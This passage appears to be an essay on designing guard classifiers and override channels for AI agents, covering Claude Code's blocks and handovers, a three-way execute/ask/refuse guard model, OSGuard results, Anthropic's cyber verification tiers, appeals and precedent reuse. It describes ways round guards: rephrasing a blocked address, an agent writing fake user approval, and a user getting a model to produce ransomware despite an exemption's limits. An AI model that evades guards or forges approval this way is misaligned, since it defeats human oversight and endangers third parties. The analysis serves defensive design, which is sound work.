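Claude Code switches to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Without this switch, a mistaken classifier could stop a task forever, as a single deputy could stop the Sejm.

However, the person who takes over may be a worse judge of danger. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If users did no better, an agent that kept proposing dangerous actions would eventually reach a reviewer who approved about six out of seven of them.

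Users will probably be more careful than that, because a prompt after three blocks is rare and signals trouble. Designers can help by showing the user which actions the classifier just blocked and why. They could also keep the classifier's hard denies in force after the handover, so the user decides only cases that depend on consent.

### Execute, ask or refuse

Ideally, a guard would consult the user before a series of blocks builds up, and only about the right actions. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue that the usual choice between "safe" and "unsafe" merges two questions: whether an action is harmful in itself, and whether this user wants it. Their guard model can execute the action, ask the user or refuse. It also writes a reason and, when it asks, a question for the user.

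The model first estimates a probability for each answer. If "refuse" is at least as probable as each of the others, it refuses. Otherwise, it calculates:

**q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))**

The action runs if q is at or above a threshold τ, and the system asks the user if q is below it. Suppose the probabilities are 50 percent for "execute", 30 percent for "ask" and 20 percent for "refuse". Then q is 62.5 percent, so the action runs if τ is 50 percent, but the system asks the user if τ is 80 percent. A hospital can therefore choose a high τ, and someone editing private notes can choose a low one, without retraining the model. Neither can use τ to override a refusal, so refusals work like hard denies.

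This protection can fail when "execute" is only slightly more probable than "refuse". If the probabilities are 36 percent for "execute", 30 for "ask" and 34 for "refuse", the model does not refuse, because "execute" is the most probable. With τ at 50 percent, the action runs even though the model put the chance that it should refuse at about one in three. For severe harms, designers would need a separate, much lower threshold for refusing.

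Chen and colleagues trained the model on records from real software, including a chat service, a hospital records system and a password manager. Two language models labeled each action, and the researchers checked the whole test set. Some records include a short profile of the user. A cautious user wants to confirm anything irreversible, while a permissive one has approved routine work in advance, so the correct label for the same action can depend on the user. Other profiles simulate an attack by including a planted instruction to skip a safety rule, to teach the model not to obey such instructions.

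On 1,436 test cases, the trained model was more accurate than all the general models in the comparison. The best general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right answer about 70 to 73 percent of the time. Models with three or four billion parameters rarely asked the user, and they ran more than 56 percent of the actions they should have asked about. DeepSeek-V3 asked users about only 3.7 percent of the actions it should have run without asking, but it ran more than 57 percent of those it should have asked about.

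The comparison was tilted toward the trained model, which had learned from thousands of cases labeled under the same rules, while the others had only a written prompt. The result is better evidence that general models are bad at identifying when to ask than of how much better a trained model would do in another company's system.

### Do explanations help the agent to do better?

A guard's reasons for blocking an action can help an agent revise its plan, just as a president's objections can help Congress revise a bill so that it gets signed. Claude Code names the rule that blocked an action, such as "Production Deploy", and the user can look up the rule's full wording. Codex instructs the agent to find a safer path and recovers from more than half of its denials.

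A veto alone does much less. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks, each set up so that the easiest method would do damage, such as overwriting an unrelated file. Every task could still be finished safely. Without a guard, the agent finished 62.2 percent of the tasks safely and 37.8 percent unsafely. With the best guard model tested, unsafe completions fell to 33.3 percent, but safe completions stayed at 62.2 percent.

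Counted in tasks, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 while safe ones stayed at 28, so on balance the guard turned two unsafe successes into failures and added no safe ones. The numbers are small, and the guard may have missed most of the danger, since it judged only 79.9 percent of single actions correctly in a separate test. But the results illustrate that stopping an agent is a different ability from steering it toward a better method.

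Giving reasons for a veto also helps anyone who wants to get around the guard. An agent told that its command was blocked for containing a certain address can try writing the address differently. An honest agent usually needs only the name of the rule to change its plan, while the guard's exact score would mainly help someone searching for a version that passes.

### Exemptions for verified professionals

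A veto can also apply to some people and not to others. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, only through programs for users it trusts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Access** | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
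| **Red Team Access** | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though high demand has made it longer |
| **Specialized Access** | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their registration details. Applicants for the upper two levels must also confirm that they carry out background checks and use devices the organization controls. These conditions address the risk, present with any exemption, that a criminal will steal a verified user's account instead of applying for one.

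Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. The exemption lifts only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester still can't get Mythos to answer a restricted question about biological viruses. By default, members can work only on their own organization's systems. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models for its clients.

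#### When does verification justify an exemption?

Verifying users can justify exempting them from a veto, because it lowers the share of requests that come from criminals. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to write an exploit comes from a criminal, and allowing a criminal's request does 10,000 times as much harm (H) as blocking a legitimate one (C). Allowing 100,000 of these requests does harm worth 1,000,000 C, while blocking them all does harm worth about 100,000 C, so the veto is right. If only one in 100,000 requests from verified users comes from a criminal, allowing 100,000 of them does harm worth 10,000 C, so the veto is wrong for this group. The break-even point is about one in 10,000, so in this example the vetting has to remove at least nine tenths of the criminals' requests. C is probably also higher for professionals, which would make an exemption easier to justify.

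The vetting may not be that good. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes applying for an exemption in April, when the program had a single level, after Claude Code refused to help with a question about settings in a common programming tool. Anthropic approved the application within days and warned that the exemption did not cover ransomware, but Helton then got the model to write some. This is one person's experience with an older version of the program, but it suggests that an exemption for legitimate work also weakened a block that was supposed to remain absolute.

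Helton compares the program with the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients, learn what normal activity looks like and examine risky accounts more closely. He also wonders whether the program is meant to prevent harm or to protect Anthropic from lawsuits over crimes committed with its models. The answer could affect the program's design, because a company worried mainly about lawsuits needs evidence that it checked, even if the checks catch few criminals.

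Other people may find the vetting too strict. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that one researcher was blocked in the morning and approved three hours later. It suggests that early approvals depended on public work tied to a known organization, such as published research or a named vulnerability. A student or self-taught researcher may have equally good intentions but no such work. Individuals can now apply for Defense Access with an ID, but penetration testing remains closed to them.

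Members also give up some privacy, because Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, though dishonest ones could use that time to improve their story.

Biology has similar programs, but they are for institutions. Anthropic gives verified life science organizations access to its most capable models for internal research. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Requiring applicants to belong to an institution excludes some harmless people,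 but an institution's biosafety committee can notice a dangerous project that an ID check would not reveal.

### Appeals, logs and precedents

Verified users can still be blocked by mistake. In an email reproduced in Fintable (2026), Anthropic's safeguards team invites members of the cybersecurity program to report suspected false positives through a special form, after which staff review the specific block. Other users can send feedback from within the product.

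An appeal of this kind is usually decided too late to help the person who files it, since someone dealing with an attack at noon cannot wait until the next day. Its main value is correcting the rule for others. People with urgent cases need a faster remedy, such as a fallback model or an override.

Appeals also correct only wrongful blocks, because users complain when a classifier blocks harmless work, but a criminal whose request got through doesn't report it. A company that adjusted its rules only in response to complaints would steadily loosen them without learning how many more harmful requests got through as a result. Companies therefore also need to examine a sample of the requests they allowed.

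Reviewing vetoes requires a record of them. Claude Code lists recently denied actions, and when the user marks one for retry, the software tells the agent that it may try again. According to Anthropic, the list omits actions that were blocked because the classifier failed to reach a verdict. Those blocks appear in the conversation, but a count based on the list alone would underestimate how often the classifier blocks actions.

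#### Can earlier decisions guide later ones?

A guard model can use past decisions to judge new actions, much as courts use precedents. Yang tested this with AgentTrust and found that reusing the verdict from the most similar earlier action was right only about 58 percent of the time, because a harmless command and a harmful one can look almost the same. Precedents worked better when a language model used them as background but still judged each new action itself.

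When the model stored all its own verdicts as precedents, its accuracy on these difficult cases rose by only two percentage points, and in some categories old mistakes caused new ones. When it stored only the verdicts that a second model agreed with, accuracy rose from 70 to 84 percent, and the share of correct precedents rose from 70 to 97 percent. Yang measured this on prepared test cases, so the gain in daily use could be smaller. The result is still a good reason to review a decision before letting it influence later ones.

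### Who should hold the override?

Buchanan and Tullock's distinction between the people who make a decision and the people it harms is useful for judging whether someone can waive a protection. They can reasonably waive one that exists for their own benefit, but not one that protects others.

If an agent wants to delete a user's own draft, the user should be able to approve it. If it wants to send a company's source code to a public website, the company should decide, because the risk extends beyond the employee using the agent. If a request could help someone spread a disease, neither the user nor the user's employer can consent on behalf of the possible victims, so the AI company has to hold the override, preferably with some outside supervision, as with the US government's role in Specialized Access.

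An agent should never have the power to overrule a veto on its own actions. If it can write "the user has approved this" where the guard will accept it as approval, it can in practice overrule the guard, even if nobody intended that. Approval must therefore come through a channel that the agent cannot write to.

An override that is too easy abolishes the veto. The share of harmful actions that a veto stops for good is:

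**protection = detection rate × (1 − share of correct blocks that people override)**

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. If the testers had been able to dismiss each block with a click and had made the same choices, the classifier would have been little more than a warning, and only 137 of the dangerous commands, or 13 percent, would have been stopped.

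An override that is too hard to use can delay necessary work, as it did for four patients in the Philadelphia drug trial. How hard it should be depends on how much time the user has and how much harm a mistaken override would do. Claude Code requires users to name the exact action they want in order to override a soft deny, which takes an honest user a few seconds and at least ensures that they know what they are approving. For a catastrophic action, a system can require a second person's agreement, much as Congress needs more than a simple majority to override a presidential veto.

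Designers should also watch how often users override the guard. If users reverse nearly every block, either the guard is usually wrong or the users have stopped reading the warnings. Someone has to examine a sample of the cases to find out which.

### Where the comparison with politics breaks down

Unlike a deputy in the Sejm, who could hold out for money or a favor for his district, a classifier doesn't bargain over its veto. Such bargaining accounts for much of the drawback of unanimity in Buchanan and Tullock's theory, and that part disappears when the veto holder is a classifier. Rousseau's tribunal would also be pointless, since the threat of punishment can't make a classifier more careful.

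But Tsebelis's theory leaves out random mistakes, which classifiers make. In the theory, adding a veto player with the same preferences as an existing one changes nothing. A second guard model with the same policy as the first, however, wrongly blocks some content that the first allows, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model of fallible screeners.

The people who choose a classifier's rules have interests of their own. Anthropic now applies its limit on frontier AI development to Opus 5.5 as well as the Fable models. A developer who thinks the limit is meant to hold back competitors can appeal only to Anthropic.

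A company under pressure to grow may also loosen a veto too far, and its users will rarely complain. Every wrong block annoys a customer, while many of the people who would be hurt when the veto misses something harmful are not customers and may never learn which model was involved.

Poland's experience is most relevant at this level, because foreign powers could profit from the liberum veto without changing it, by paying the people who used it. A classifier's veto is likewise only as trustworthy as the people who can change its rules and grant exemptions from it. An outside body could examine a sample of blocks, overrides and exemptions, and publish how many it considered mistaken. It would not need the power to reverse any of them. Like the General Assembly's debates, its reports would force the veto's owner to defend its choices in public, and they would provide evidence that user complaints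 cannot.
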